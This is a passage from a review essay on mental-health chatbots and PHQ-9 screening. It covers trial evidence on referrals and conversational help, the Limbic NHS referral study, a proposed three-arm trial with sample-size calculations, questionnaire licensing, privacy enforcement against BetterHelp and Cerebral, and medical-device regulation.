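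Heston (2023), in *Evaluating Risk Progression in Mental Health Chatbots Using Escalating Prompts*, gave 25 mental-health chatbots built on ChatGPT-3.5 the nine PHQ-9 symptoms one after another, each as a statement that began "Nearly every day". On average, the chatbots first suggested a human at about the fourth statement, and stopped to insist on professional help only at the eighth or ninth. Only two gave a suicide hotline when they stopped. Heston treats the late stop as dangerous, but the statement about suicidal thoughts came last, so a chatbot that stopped there was responding to the first mention of suicide. Failing to give a hotline is more serious, though current assistants mostly provide one.

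### Whether people use a referral

A helpline number is useful only if people contact the helpline, and many don't. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock reported the most relevant trial in 2019. It took place on Koko, then an app where people posted about their troubles and other users replied. When software identified a post that suggested a crisis, the app gave its writer a list of crisis services. Only 21.8% of these people said they were very likely to use one. The reasons people chose most often for hesitating were that they "just want to chat" and that their thoughts were too intense.

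The researchers had randomly assigned half of the app's users to receive a short automated message designed to address such reasons. A few hours later, users who had received the message reported 23% higher use of crisis services than those who had not. This increase is relative, so if 20 in 100 people would have contacted a service anyway, the message would raise that to about 25.

The trial has weaknesses. Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up question, and the researchers relied on participants' own accounts of what they had done. The messages also dealt with crises, so they might do less for someone who is depressed but in no immediate danger. Still, the intervention took only a minute or two and required no score. An assistant could easily copy it by giving a helpline number and then asking whether anything would make it hard to call. Someone who fears that the helpline will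 send the police, for example, needs that worry addressed more than they need the number repeated. The assistant would have to answer honestly, and Anthropic tells Claude not to make blanket promises about confidentiality or the involvement of the authorities, because practices vary.

It is harder to say how much the call then helps. Anthropic tells Claude's users that studies consistently find that crisis counselling reduces distress. These studies usually compare how callers feel at the start and end of a call, because no helpline could turn away half its callers for an experiment. People tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later without the call.

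Referral to ordinary care also has a low success rate. In the American college trial, *Population-Based RCT of a Digital Cognitive-Behavioural Guided Self-Help Intervention*, 30.2% of the students referred to their college's usual services had used any service six months later. These students had already screened positive or shown high risk, and their colleges had services to offer. The German DISCOVER trial likewise found little benefit from a page that combined a score with advice and a booking link. Plain referral is therefore a weak standard to compare a questionnaire against, though a referral that addresses the person's own obstacles to care may be a stronger one.

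### Whether a conversation leads people to help

Motivational interviewing is the best-developed conversational method for encouraging someone to seek help. The counsellor avoids arguing, asks what the person would like to change, and draws out their own reasons for and against changing it. A chatbot could imitate this style, and it would suit the people in DISCOVER who doubted that treatment would help them.

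American researchers led by Cheryl King tested an online version called eBridge with college students at increased risk of suicide. Students filled in a screening survey, then received personal feedback and could exchange messages with a trained counsellor. The pilot trial, published in 2015, included 76 students. Two months later, those offered eBridge were more ready to seek help and more likely to have started treatment.

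The full trial, published in 2022, was disappointing. About 40,000 students at four universities completed the survey, and the researchers randomly assigned 3,363 who were at risk and not in treatment. Offering students eBridge made no difference to whether they obtained mental-health services within six months. Only 21% of those offered it sent the counsellor any messages, and 10% sent three or more.

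Students who wrote to the counsellor were more likely to get treatment than those who didn't. The conversation may have helped the few who had it, but it is equally possible that students who were already willing to seek help were more willing to answer a counsellor. A comparison of the two whole groups, which avoids this problem, showed no effect.

The low uptake in eBridge may matter less for a chatbot. The eBridge students had answered an emailed survey and then had to decide whether to talk to a stranger, whereas someone who types "I think I might be depressed" to a chatbot has already started the conversation. But eBridge's counsellors were human, and a student might take a person's encouragement more seriously than a machine's. The trial therefore doesn't show whether a conversation with a chatbot would work.

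Researchers have also designed chatbots for use after a positive screen. In 2022, Shah and colleagues described Alex, a chatbot for people whose answers to an online questionnaire showed they were likely to have an eating disorder. It explained the condition, used elements of motivational interviewing, recommended next steps and checked in again later. The study tested usability with 21 participants, so it can't show whether Alex led more people to get treatment. The design is still useful because it combines screening with conversation, so that people learn their result and then talk about what is stopping them from acting on it.

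A good conversation may also reduce help-seeking. A user who feels better after an hour with a chatbot may put off calling a doctor, and the people on Koko who "just want to chat" may have been making that choice. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and it trains the model to encourage relationships with real people. A questionnaire is over in three minutes, so it is less likely to become a substitute for care. Any comparison of the two should therefore measure whether people reach human help, as well as how they feel when they close the chat.

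### The Limbic study in the English health service

The largest study of a chatbot that gives the PHQ-9 and brings people into treatment was of Limbic Access, which is used on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, England's national programme of psychological therapy for anxiety and depression. Most patients refer themselves. The chatbot opens automatically when somebody visits a service's website, checks whether they are eligible, collects their contact details and gives the PHQ-9 and several other questionnaires. It then adds the answers to the person's referral record for a clinician to use.

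Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, matched each of 14 services that introduced the Limbic chatbot with a similar service that offered an ordinary web form. They counted referrals in the three months before and after the launch. The 28 services received about 129,400 referrals in total. Referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others.

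The counts behind these percentages appear in The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a critique by a researcher without ties to the company:

| Services | Referrals before | Referrals after | Rise in referrals | Rise as a share of the earlier count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with Limbic | 30,690 | 36,070 | 5,380 | 17.5% |
| 14 without | 30,425 | 32,240 | 1,815 | 6.0% |

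The published 15% seems to come from dividing the increase by the later count instead of the earlier one. Dividing by the earlier count, as is usual, raises the chatbot's advantage from 9 percentage points to about 11 or 12.

Referrals rose more among some groups that often have trouble getting care. *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024) reports that, in the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, they increased by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people. In the comparison services, referrals from non-binary people fell by 5%, according to The Mental Elf. Non-binary people are a small share of patients, so a modest number of extra referrals can produce a very large percentage increase.

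These are good results for a health service, but they are observational. Each service chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may have been keener to attract patients in other ways. Habicht and colleagues reply that none of the services introduced Limbic as part of a wider digital programme and that the rise came soon after each launch. These points make other explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

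Their statistical test also makes the result look more certain than it is. It treats each of the 129,400 referrals as independent, although it was 14 services that chose to use Limbic. If a local advertising campaign doubled referrals in two or three of those services, the test would count every extra patient as separate evidence for the chatbot. Comparing the 14 matched pairs would show whether the rise was widespread.

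Five of the six researchers worked for Limbic and owned shares in it, and the sixth was a paid consultant. They declare this, and the referral counts come from national statistics that the company does not control. Their financial interest matters more for their choices in the analysis and their broader claims. For instance, they estimate that the chatbot had brought about 14,000 additional patients "into treatment". They appear to have taken 9% of the roughly 157,000 people who had used the chatbot, but the 9 points describe all referrals to a service, by any route. The study also counted referrals, and some referred patients never start treatment.

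Sin makes a similar objection, asking "But to what end?" If a service gains referrals but no therapists, patients may just wait at a later stage instead. There was no sign of this in the first three months, when waiting times and the share of people who received an assessment changed similarly in the two groups, but a backlog could take longer to build up.

The main limitation for a decision about questionnaires is that Limbic changed several things at once. Visitors to the other services had to find a form and fill it in alone, whereas the chatbot opened by itself and guided its visitors with encouraging replies. It also gave the PHQ-9 at referral. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, a second study of Limbic by some of its developers, Talking Therapies patients usually answer these questionnaires later, in a first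 assessment by phone. The extra questions might have encouraged people to continue, or they might have put some off while the easier route brought in many more. The comparison with other services can't show which happened.

Patients' comments hint that the questions helped. Of the people who completed a referral with Limbic, 29% left a comment, and Habicht and colleagues used a language-processing model to sort 42,332 comments into themes. Most of the praise was for convenience, but some people also wrote that the process had made them realise they might have a mental-health condition or need treatment. Asian and Black patients wrote this more often than White patients. Sin thinks that symptom questionnaires can help people recognise their needs in this way.

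The evidence is thin, though. The comments averaged 51 characters, about one short sentence, and the model was only moderately accurate at sorting them. Everyone who commented had finished the referral, so nobody who gave up at the questionnaire could say why. Another common theme was relief at not having to deal with a person, but Sin points out that the ordinary web form didn't involve a person either.

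The published version adds a randomised experiment that compared Limbic with a web form and with an interactive chatbot that did not use AI. Participants rated Limbic the best to use, but The Mental Elf notes that they were only imagining that they needed a referral. The experiment can't show which format would lead more people to treatment.

The Limbic findings don't transfer easily to ChatGPT or Claude, because Limbic's users were already on the website of a service that could treat them and was ready to receive the referral. The nearest equivalent for a general-purpose assistant would be to help someone in England find their local Talking Therapies service and complete its form. The Limbic study suggests that making this kind of referral easier may achieve more than adding a questionnaire score to it.

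### Guided self-help for college students

The American college trial offered some students guided self-help on a phone instead of a referral. After six months, 74.4% of them had used a service, compared with 30.2% of those referred, according to *Population-Based RCT of a Digital Cognitive-Behavioural Guided Self-Help Intervention*.

The gap of 44 percentage points probably includes use of the self-help programme itself, so it doesn't mean that far more students saw a therapist. It does show that people accept help much more often when it is available immediately than when they have to arrange it. At two years the gap had narrowed but was still significant.

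The effect on health was much smaller than the effect on uptake. The 23% lower odds of having a disorder at six months amount to at most about 6.5 fewer students with a disorder in every 100, whatever share of the referral group still had one. Many of the extra students who used a service therefore either would have recovered anyway or did not recover. A trial of chatbot replies should measure health as well as clicks or first appointments, since a large rise in either might improve health only modestly.

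Screening was necessary to find these students because most had presumably not asked for help. A person who tells a chatbot that they feel depressed has already identified themselves. The trial raises the possibility that an assistant could offer this person a tested self-help programme without scoring them first, although the trial did not test this.

### A trial of all three replies

None of these trials compares a questionnaire, a plain referral and a supportive conversation. The DISCOVER, Australian, eBridge and college trials gave everyone a questionnaire. The Koko trial compared two kinds of referral, and the Limbic study compared two routes into the same service. There is therefore only indirect evidence about which of the three a chatbot should offer when somebody writes "I think I might be depressed".

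Researchers could test these options directly. They would recruit adults who had just sent an assistant a message of this kind, ask for their consent and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get a link to the standard form and an explanation of their score. The second would get a brief recommendation to see a doctor, with local contact details. The third would talk with the assistant about what had been happening and what might stop them from getting help. For safety, everyone would see the same contact details and crisis numbers before they left, so the groups would differ only in what came before.

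The second and third groups must not fill in the PHQ-9 at the start. If the questions themselves prompt people to seek help, as DISCOVER's participants suggested, giving everyone the questionnaire would hide the effect the trial was meant to measure. The researchers would rely on randomisation to make the groups similar, and measure depression for the first time at follow-up.

The main outcome could be whether the person had contacted a doctor or mental-health professional within three months, checked against medical records where participants allowed it. The researchers should also record who started treatment, how severe people's symptoms were at six months and how long they had spent talking to the chatbot. Telephone interviews at follow-up would show how many people had started treatment without having a disorder. People with a clear plan for suicide should not enter the trial, because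 they need an urgent response.

Safety monitoring needs care because of the unexplained rise in suicidal thoughts after feedback in DISCOVER. Researchers should ask about suicidal thoughts within a few days, using a better measure than item 9, and have clinicians ready to phone anyone whose answers are worrying. But these questions and calls are also a form of help, so they could make differences between the groups harder to detect. One solution is to ask a randomly chosen half of each group early and the other half only at three months. An independent committee would review the results as they arrived and stop any reply that appeared to do harm.

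The trial's size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that 20% of people seek help after a plain referral and a better reply would raise this to 25%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090 people. The same formula gives the numbers for other aims:

| Difference to detect between two groups | People needed per group |
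|---|---|
| Help-seeking, 20% against 25% | 1,090 |
| The same, corrected for comparing all three pairs of groups | 1,450 |
| Starting treatment, 25.2% against 28.8% (the gap seen in DISCOVER) | 2,400 |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts, 6.4% against 10.2% (also from DISCOVER) | 820 |
| Suicide attempts, 0.5% against 1% | 4,700 |

A trial with 1,090 people per group could therefore detect a rise in suicidal thoughts like the one in DISCOVER, but would probably miss even a doubling of suicide attempts. Halving the sample for the early safety questions would also make a rise in suicidal thoughts harder to detect, which is a reason to recruit more people.

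These numbers refer to people who answer the follow-up questions. If two-thirds dropped out, as in the Australian trial, researchers would need to recruit about 9,800 people to keep 3,270. The results would still be biased if people who had found help were more or less likely than others to reply, so researchers would do better to spend money on reminders and phone calls than on more recruits. A company whose assistant answers health questions from hundreds of millions of people a week could find 9,800 volunteers quickly, but it should leave the analysis to outsiders.

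A health service could answer a narrower question more cheaply by having its referral chatbot ask a random half of its visitors the PHQ-9. The other half would answer it at their first phone assessment, as most Talking Therapies patients already do. Everything else about the chatbot would stay the same. The service would then count how many people in each half completed a referral, attended an assessment and began treatment, using records it already keeps.

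## Copyright in the questionnaires and privacy of the answers

Offering a screener also depends on whether the chatbot's operator may use the questionnaire and handle the answers. Anyone may copy the PHQ-9, but the copyright owners of some other questionnaires charge for them or restrict online copies. Privacy is the harder problem. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has accused two mental health companies of passing questionnaire answers to advertising platforms.

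### What a licence controls

Copyright protects the wording of a questionnaire, and a licence can set separate terms for each use. For example, UCLA lets professionals use the RCADS, a questionnaire on anxiety and depression in young people, with their own patients. It requires written permission to adopt the questionnaire across an organisation, use it in a study, translate it, build it into a health record system or write a new version. Reusing a single question counts as writing a new version. Copyright owners can also charge for each copy or each person tested.

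A chatbot that administers a questionnaire may do several of these things in one conversation. If a user asks for the questions in Polish or in simpler words, a language model will usually provide them, even if the developer has permission to use only the English original.

Linking to a questionnaire avoids most of these problems because the questions stay on somebody else's page. In the *Svensson* case (2014), the European Union's highest court held that linking to a work its owner has made freely available online needs no further permission. Two years later, in *GS Media*, the court was stricter about linking for profit to unauthorised copies, so an assistant should link to an official page or a licensed copy. The notice on *The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS)* (2020), a copy from the Black Dog Institute, an Australian research institute, lets people download and share the form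 unchanged but forbids commercial use and hosting on any other website. An assistant could link to that page but shouldn't paste the form into a chat.

### Terms for the main questionnaires

The terms below come from the questionnaires' owners, except those for the Edinburgh scale, which come second-hand from the documentation of CamCOPS, a program for recording clinical assessments.

| Questionnaire | Owner | Cost | Permission needed | Changes to the wording |
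|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Pfizer | Free | None to copy, translate, display or distribute | Not mentioned |
| C-SSRS | Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene | Free in community and healthcare settings and for nonprofit or federally funded research; fees for electronic versions in other trials | Licence and certification for those electronic versions | Certified versions need approval for any change |
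| ASQ | Public domain | Free | None | No copyright limit |
| Beck Depression Inventory-II | Pearson | From $3.90 per digital use | Written permission to copy or display items | On request |
| Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale | Royal College of Psychiatrists | Free photocopies for a clinician's or researcher's own use | Written permission to distribute copies or publish online | Copies must be complete |
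| WHO-5 | World Health Organization (WHO) | Free for non-commercial use | On request for commercial use | Allowed non-commercially, under the same licence |

Pfizer announced in 2010 that people could download the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 "without copyright restriction and at no charge". The usual notice, which appears on North Dakota Health and Human Services' *PHQ 9 and GAD 7* (2020), lets people reproduce, translate, display or distribute the forms. It doesn't mention rewording, but given Pfizer's announcement, accuracy is a better reason than copyright to keep the original wording.

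Old copyright notices remain in circulation and could easily mislead a developer who relies on a form found online. NHS Scotland's *GAD-7 Anxiety* still carries the line "All rights reserved", which makes a free questionnaire look restricted. Premier Pediatrics' *Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* (2026) still prints the scale's 1987 notice, which let anyone reproduce it with proper credit. But according to CamCOPS's *Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS)*, the Royal College of Psychiatrists said in 2013 to ignore that notice and use the stricter terms in the table. The College also refused to let CamCOPS include the questions, so the program only records the answers, and clinicians need their own licensed copy.

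The C-SSRS has two sets of terms, and neither clearly covers a commercial assistant. The Columbia Lighthouse Project offers the scale free in "community and healthcare settings", and in its 2022 brochure it offers to help organisations modify it. But Clario, which supplies technology for clinical trials, describes an exclusive licence for electronic versions in its *C-SSRS licensing process*. Clario charges $40,000 to start, $7,500 a year for support, $5,000 to certify each English version and $4 each time someone takes the scale. At that rate, 100,000 uses would cost $400,000 on top of the fixed fees.

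Clario's terms refer to trial participants, so they may not apply to a public chatbot. If they did, they would be hard for a language model to meet, because developers must submit screenshots of every screen to show that they have reproduced the text, scoring and order faithfully. A model that rewords the questions each time has no fixed screens to submit. A company should get a written answer from the owner before building the scale into an assistant. Linking to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's free phone app is simpler.

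The ASQ has no such difficulty. The *Information Sheet* from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) calls it a "public domain tool, free of charge", and NIMH provides translations into more than 20 languages. The Indian Health Service, which runs clinics for Native Americans, tells its staff to ask the questions exactly as written, but for consistent results rather than copyright reasons. The ASQ also assumes that staff are present, and the right to use it doesn't provide them. If a patient is having suicidal thoughts right now, NIMH tells the clinic to keep them in sight until someone has evaluated them.

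The WHO-5 is a gentler alternative that doesn't mention suicide. It asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life over the past two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 25, and a score below 13 suggests that someone needs further assessment. WHO took over the copyright and released the questionnaire under a Creative Commons licence that lets people adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they share the result on the same terms (WHO, 2024). A free reply from a company that sells subscriptions may or may not count as "non-commercial", so a commercial provider would be wise to ask WHO. It should also check translations separately, since the Spanish version predates WHO's ownership of the English one.

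### A request for the Beck inventory in simpler words

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to take them through the Beck Depression Inventory in simpler language. The inventory has 21 items, each with four statements of increasing severity, and Pearson sells it only to qualified buyers. If the chatbot recites the original statements, it copies the test. Pearson's *Legal Policies* (2021) forbid displaying the items or reading them aloud online without written permission, and Pearson's *Permission & Licensing* applies the rule to questions "regardless of the number of lines or items involved".

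A paraphrase is harder to judge. Copyright protects the way someone has expressed an idea but not the idea itself, so Pearson can't stop anyone from asking about guilt or sleep. An assistant that asks in its own words whether the user has been feeling guilty probably doesn't infringe. One that goes through all 21 symptoms in the original order, writes four graded statements for each and applies the Beck scoring takes much more, and a court might call the result an unauthorised adaptation. It is unsettled how much of the questionnaire a model must change to avoid that, and whether the user who asked for the copy or the company whose model wrote it would be responsible.

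An American developer could claim fair use, a defence that depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Pearson argues that copying a test nearly always fails on most of these factors. Its point about the market is good, because a free version in a chat could replace a test that costs at least $3.90. But Pearson is describing its own legal position, and its terms of sale don't bind a developer who never bought the test. Its claim that its tests are trade secrets is also difficult to defend for any questions that are already public.

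A developer would gain little by establishing that a paraphrased questionnaire doesn't infringe copyright. A looser paraphrase is legally safer, but the evidence on the original's accuracy applies less to it. The chatbot could instead explain that the Beck Depression Inventory is sold to professionals, and offer a link to the PHQ-9.

### Which privacy laws apply

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them. It doesn't cover people who type their own health information into a consumer assistant (MedCity News, 2026). HIPAA could therefore protect the same nine answers in a clinic's chatbot but not in ChatGPT.

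Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* lists rules that can apply to health data shared with a chatbot, including the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, its rule on reporting health data breaches, and state laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is therefore slightly too bleak when she says in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises", which OpenAI can change. But protection varies by state, and few users will know which laws cover them.

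The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whoever holds it. A provider generally needs the user's explicit consent, or one of a few other legal grounds, to process the data, and users can ask to see or delete it. It is less clear what counts as explicit consent when somebody mentions suicide halfway through a conversation about something else. A questionnaire removes some of the doubt because the provider can ask for consent before the first question.

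### What the providers keep

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out in *The health AI agent rush* that ordinary health conversations have the same default privacy settings as a request for a birthday card. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train their models on users' health data, according to MedCity News, and OpenAI says it encrypts conversations in storage and in transit. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* reports that OpenAI adds extra encryption to ChatGPT Health conversations and keeps them apart from other chats.

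Someone who types "I think I might be depressed" into an ordinary chat may not get those extra protections. Before answering nine questions, they should check the settings, particularly whether the provider can use the chat for training. OpenAI's safety summaries may help ChatGPT respond well next time, but they can also preserve an answer about suicide beyond the chat in which the user gave it. A partner or parent who shares the device may also be able to read the chat history.

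### What BetterHelp and Cerebral did with answers

BetterHelp, an online counselling company, asked new customers to fill in a questionnaire before matching them with a therapist. The questionnaire included questions about suicidal thoughts and medication, according to Fortune (2023). As customers filled it in, BetterHelp assured them their information would "stay private between you and your counselor", as quoted in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*.

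The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. According to Fair, an FTC lawyer, BetterHelp told Facebook whether 1.5 million people had been in therapy before. The FTC doesn't say in its documents that BetterHelp passed on answers about suicide. BetterHelp also displayed a seal suggesting that it complied with HIPAA, although no government agency or other outside body had checked.

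In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, mainly as partial refunds, and to stop sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp said the information was limited and encrypted. It also said the practice was standard in the industry, which is worrying if true. The FTC had also alleged that sharing health information without express consent was unfair even if it broke no promise. That theory could protect chatbot users when a company has made no promises about privacy, but BetterHelp settled, so no court ruled on it.

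The FTC brought a similar case against Cerebral, an online mental health provider. It alleged in 2024 that tracking code in Cerebral's websites and apps had sent sensitive data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The data included answers to a mental health questionnaire, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC announces health privacy enforcement action against telehealth company Cerebral*. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million, most of it for making subscriptions hard to cancel, and accepted a ban on using health data for most advertising.

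Cerebral had clinicians and still leaked its patients' data, so a link to a clinical service doesn't guarantee privacy. Cerebral was not unusual. The Markup's *Cerebral to pay 7 million fine and limit health data use* (2024) cites an earlier investigation in which 49 of 50 telehealth websites shared health data through big technology companies' trackers. In 2017 Simon Gilbody worried that companies would use screening data for marketing. His worry now looks well founded, though he had drug companies in mind, and BetterHelp and Cerebral were advertising their own services.

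### Whether a link lowers the risk

When an assistant links to a questionnaire instead of asking the questions, its provider doesn't receive the nine answers. The provider still knows that the user asked about depression, and it will learn the score if the user comes back to discuss it. The site hosting the questionnaire receives the answers and may share them.

The campaign group Privacy International tested nine popular depression-test websites in 2019. The group's *Taking a depression test online?* reports that four of them shared answers or scores with at least one other company. The French site Doctissimo sent each answer to the company that supplied its quiz, with an identifier that could link the answers to one person.

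New Zealand's depression.org.nz put all nine of a user's answers and the total score in the web address of the results page. Browsers passed that address to every outside company with content on the page, including Facebook and Google's advertising service. In the example that Privacy International published, the total was 18 and the ninth answer was 3, or "nearly every day". If the site used the usual PHQ-9 order, that answer was about thoughts of death or self-harm.

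These findings are old, and some sites have improved. In a follow-up, Privacy International found that Doctissimo and depression.org.nz were still sharing answers. It complained about Doctissimo to the French data protection authority, which fined the company €380,000 in 2023, partly for collecting health data through its quizzes without valid consent. The findings don't establish whether the same sites share answers today or whether other sites are safe.

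Linking to a screening site therefore lowers the privacy risk if the site is well built, but may raise it if the site is full of trackers. A user who is signed in to an assistant has usually given it an email address, whereas a good screening site doesn't need a name. The safest questionnaire would calculate the score on the user's device and send no data. Developers can inspect a site's network traffic, which most users can't, so they should choose a few pages and test them regularly for leaks. An assistant that links to whatever a web search returns leaves these checks to a user who may be in distress.

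### Telling a sound site from a poor one

Users can still check some things themselves. A sound site identifies the questionnaire and who runs the page, and it keeps the original questions and answer options. It describes the result as a screen, not a diagnosis, explains what to do next after a high or low score, and makes crisis contacts easy to find before and after the questions. A site is probably meant to attract customers if it hides the score until the user enters an email address or follows every high score with an offer of its own paid treatment.

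The site should say plainly whether it stores the answers and who else receives them, and it should make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. Doctissimo once treated scrolling on its page as consent to share data with 448 advertising partners. Users can also check the address bar when the result appears. If it contains a string of numbers that matches their answers, the site is handling those answers carelessly.

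Official-looking signs are weaker evidence. BetterHelp's HIPAA seal meant nothing, and depression.org.nz belonged to a national public health programme. Even the mood quiz on the NHS website sent its final score to Adobe, which supplies analytics software. The NHS replied that the scores were linked only to a random identifier that couldn't be traced to anyone. That is much better than sending named answers to an advertiser, but people who took the quiz probably didn't expect Adobe to receive their scores.

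## Regulation and responsibility for acting on a result

When a user answers "nearly every day" to item 9 of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, the answer calls for a response, whatever the user means by it. The response they get depends mostly on who runs the chatbot.

### A positive answer in the middle of the night

In a well-run clinic service, the chatbot detects an answer that suggests suicide risk at once, asks whether the user is in immediate danger, shows a crisis line and alerts a named clinician. The clinician follows a written escalation rule that sets out how quickly to phone, what to do if nobody picks up, and when to call an ambulance. The clinician records each decision and the reasons for it, and a colleague later audits a sample of the records for late or missing calls.

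Many outpatient services close at night, so an alert about a user's answer may sit in an inbox until nine the next morning. A service can pay for night cover or arrange for a 24-hour crisis team to take over. If it does neither, its chatbot has to tell the user plainly that nobody will read the answer before morning, and give the numbers of services that are open. Someone who thinks the clinic has seen the answer may wait for a call instead of phoning for help, which would leave them worse off than if the chatbot had no connection to a clinic.

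A general-purpose assistant has none of these arrangements by default. It can show a crisis line, ask about immediate danger and keep talking, but nobody phones the user the next day. The company's staff may review flagged conversations, but they do so to improve the product, not to look after the user. The company's involvement usually ends when the user closes the window.

Follow-up takes a lot of staff time, even for a clinic. In the Ohio psychiatric clinic described earlier, 24% of patients answered item 9 positively. At that rate, a service receiving 1,000 questionnaires a week would have about 240 positive answers. If the call and note for each took 20 minutes, follow-up would occupy about two full-time clinicians.

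The numbers are far bigger for a large assistant. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and estimated that 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which comes to 1.2 million people a week. Calling each of them for twenty minutes would take 400,000 hours a week, or more than 10,000 full-time staff. A company could afford to call a small fraction of them, but it would have to choose whom to call using the kind of risk prediction that has worked badly so far.

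### The parts that software can supply

Clinical governance means the arrangements for deciding who is responsible for a health tool's quality, safety and follow-up. England has two standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses it. Both organisations must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case. For a chatbot that gives the PHQ-9, hazards would include a model that records a hesitant yes as a no and an alert that arrives on a public holiday, when staff may not be available to respond.

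Working through the 3 a.m. example gives a list of requirements, and software can meet only some of them:

| Requirement | What software can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the answer | Apply a fixed rule to item 9 | Choose the rule and look for missed cases |
| Respond at once | Ask about danger and show local crisis services | Approve the wording and keep the numbers current |
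| Assess the person | Collect answers to further questions | Talk to the person and decide what they need |
| Follow up | Send an alert, and repeat it if nobody opens it | Phone, visit or call an ambulance |
| Keep a record | Store the answer, the time and the messages shown | Record the decision and the reasons |
| Audit the service | Count alerts and measure delays | Investigate failures and fix them |
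| Take responsibility | Nothing | Name a clinician and an organisation who will answer for the result |

A general-purpose assistant can do everything in the middle column, and it should do the first two rows well whether or not it offers a questionnaire. It can't provide what is in the right-hand column by writing better messages. A company could provide some of it by contracting with a crisis service to take over conversations, but the contract would still have to specify who is responsible when the user doesn't reply.

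### When a scored questionnaire becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Software legally counts as a device if it is intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that a company's words, the product's design and the way the company distributes it can be evidence of that intention.

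The PHQ-9 can therefore count as a medical device in one product and not in another. If an assistant recites the questions because a user asked for them, there is little sign that the company built it to detect depression. A button like Google's "check if you're clinically depressed" would be good evidence that it did. A disclaimer such as "this is not a diagnosis" helps the company's case, but it can't outweigh a design and an advertisement that suggest the product is meant to detect depression.

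Health software in the United States falls into three groups. Some, such as an app with daily tips for reducing stress, is not a medical device. Some may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA oversees the rest, which often needs its permission before sale.

A scored PHQ-9 would have trouble qualifying for the first group as a "general wellness" product. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), reissued in January, excludes products whose stated purpose is to screen for a disease. It also excludes products that refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, though in a passage mainly about sensors such as blood pressure monitors. "You scored 12, which suggests moderate depression" names a disease and applies a threshold. The guidance lets a wellness product suggest that seeing a professional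 may help, provided the product doesn't name a condition or call the result abnormal. A chatbot that asked about sleep and stress and then made that suggestion might qualify.

A chatbot that offers the PHQ-9 is more likely to fall into the second group, software for which the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples include software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of health facility. A chatbot that scores the PHQ-9 and advises a user to see a doctor does something very similar. The argument is weaker for item 9, because the agency grants this discretion to low-risk software, and mishandling an answer about suicide can be fatal.

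American law also exempts some software that supports a health professional's decisions from regulation as a medical device, and this exemption may cover a service chatbot that shows the score only to clinicians. The FDA's guidance used to exclude software that produced a risk score, but the January 2026 update removed that language, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. The exemption doesn't cover advice given to patients, so it wouldn't apply to an assistant that tells users their score.

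European Union law also starts from the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause a serious decline in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death. A PHQ-9 chatbot sold for detecting depression looks like Class IIa, but a regulator could reasonably ask whether item 9, which covers thoughts of death or self-harm, puts it in a higher class.

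Britain still classifies software under rules it took from an older EU directive, and these put some diagnostic software in Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. Limbic says that its referral chatbot for the English health service has the higher Class IIa status, which requires assessment by an approved body. A service can check this by asking for the certificate and looking the product up in the public register kept by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Certification would apply to the purpose the company declared. It wouldn't show that the chatbot gets more people into treatment or ensure that the clinic has staff at night.

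### The FDA's advisory committee

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those that increase access to mental health professionals. That last phrase could cover a referral chatbot such as Limbic.

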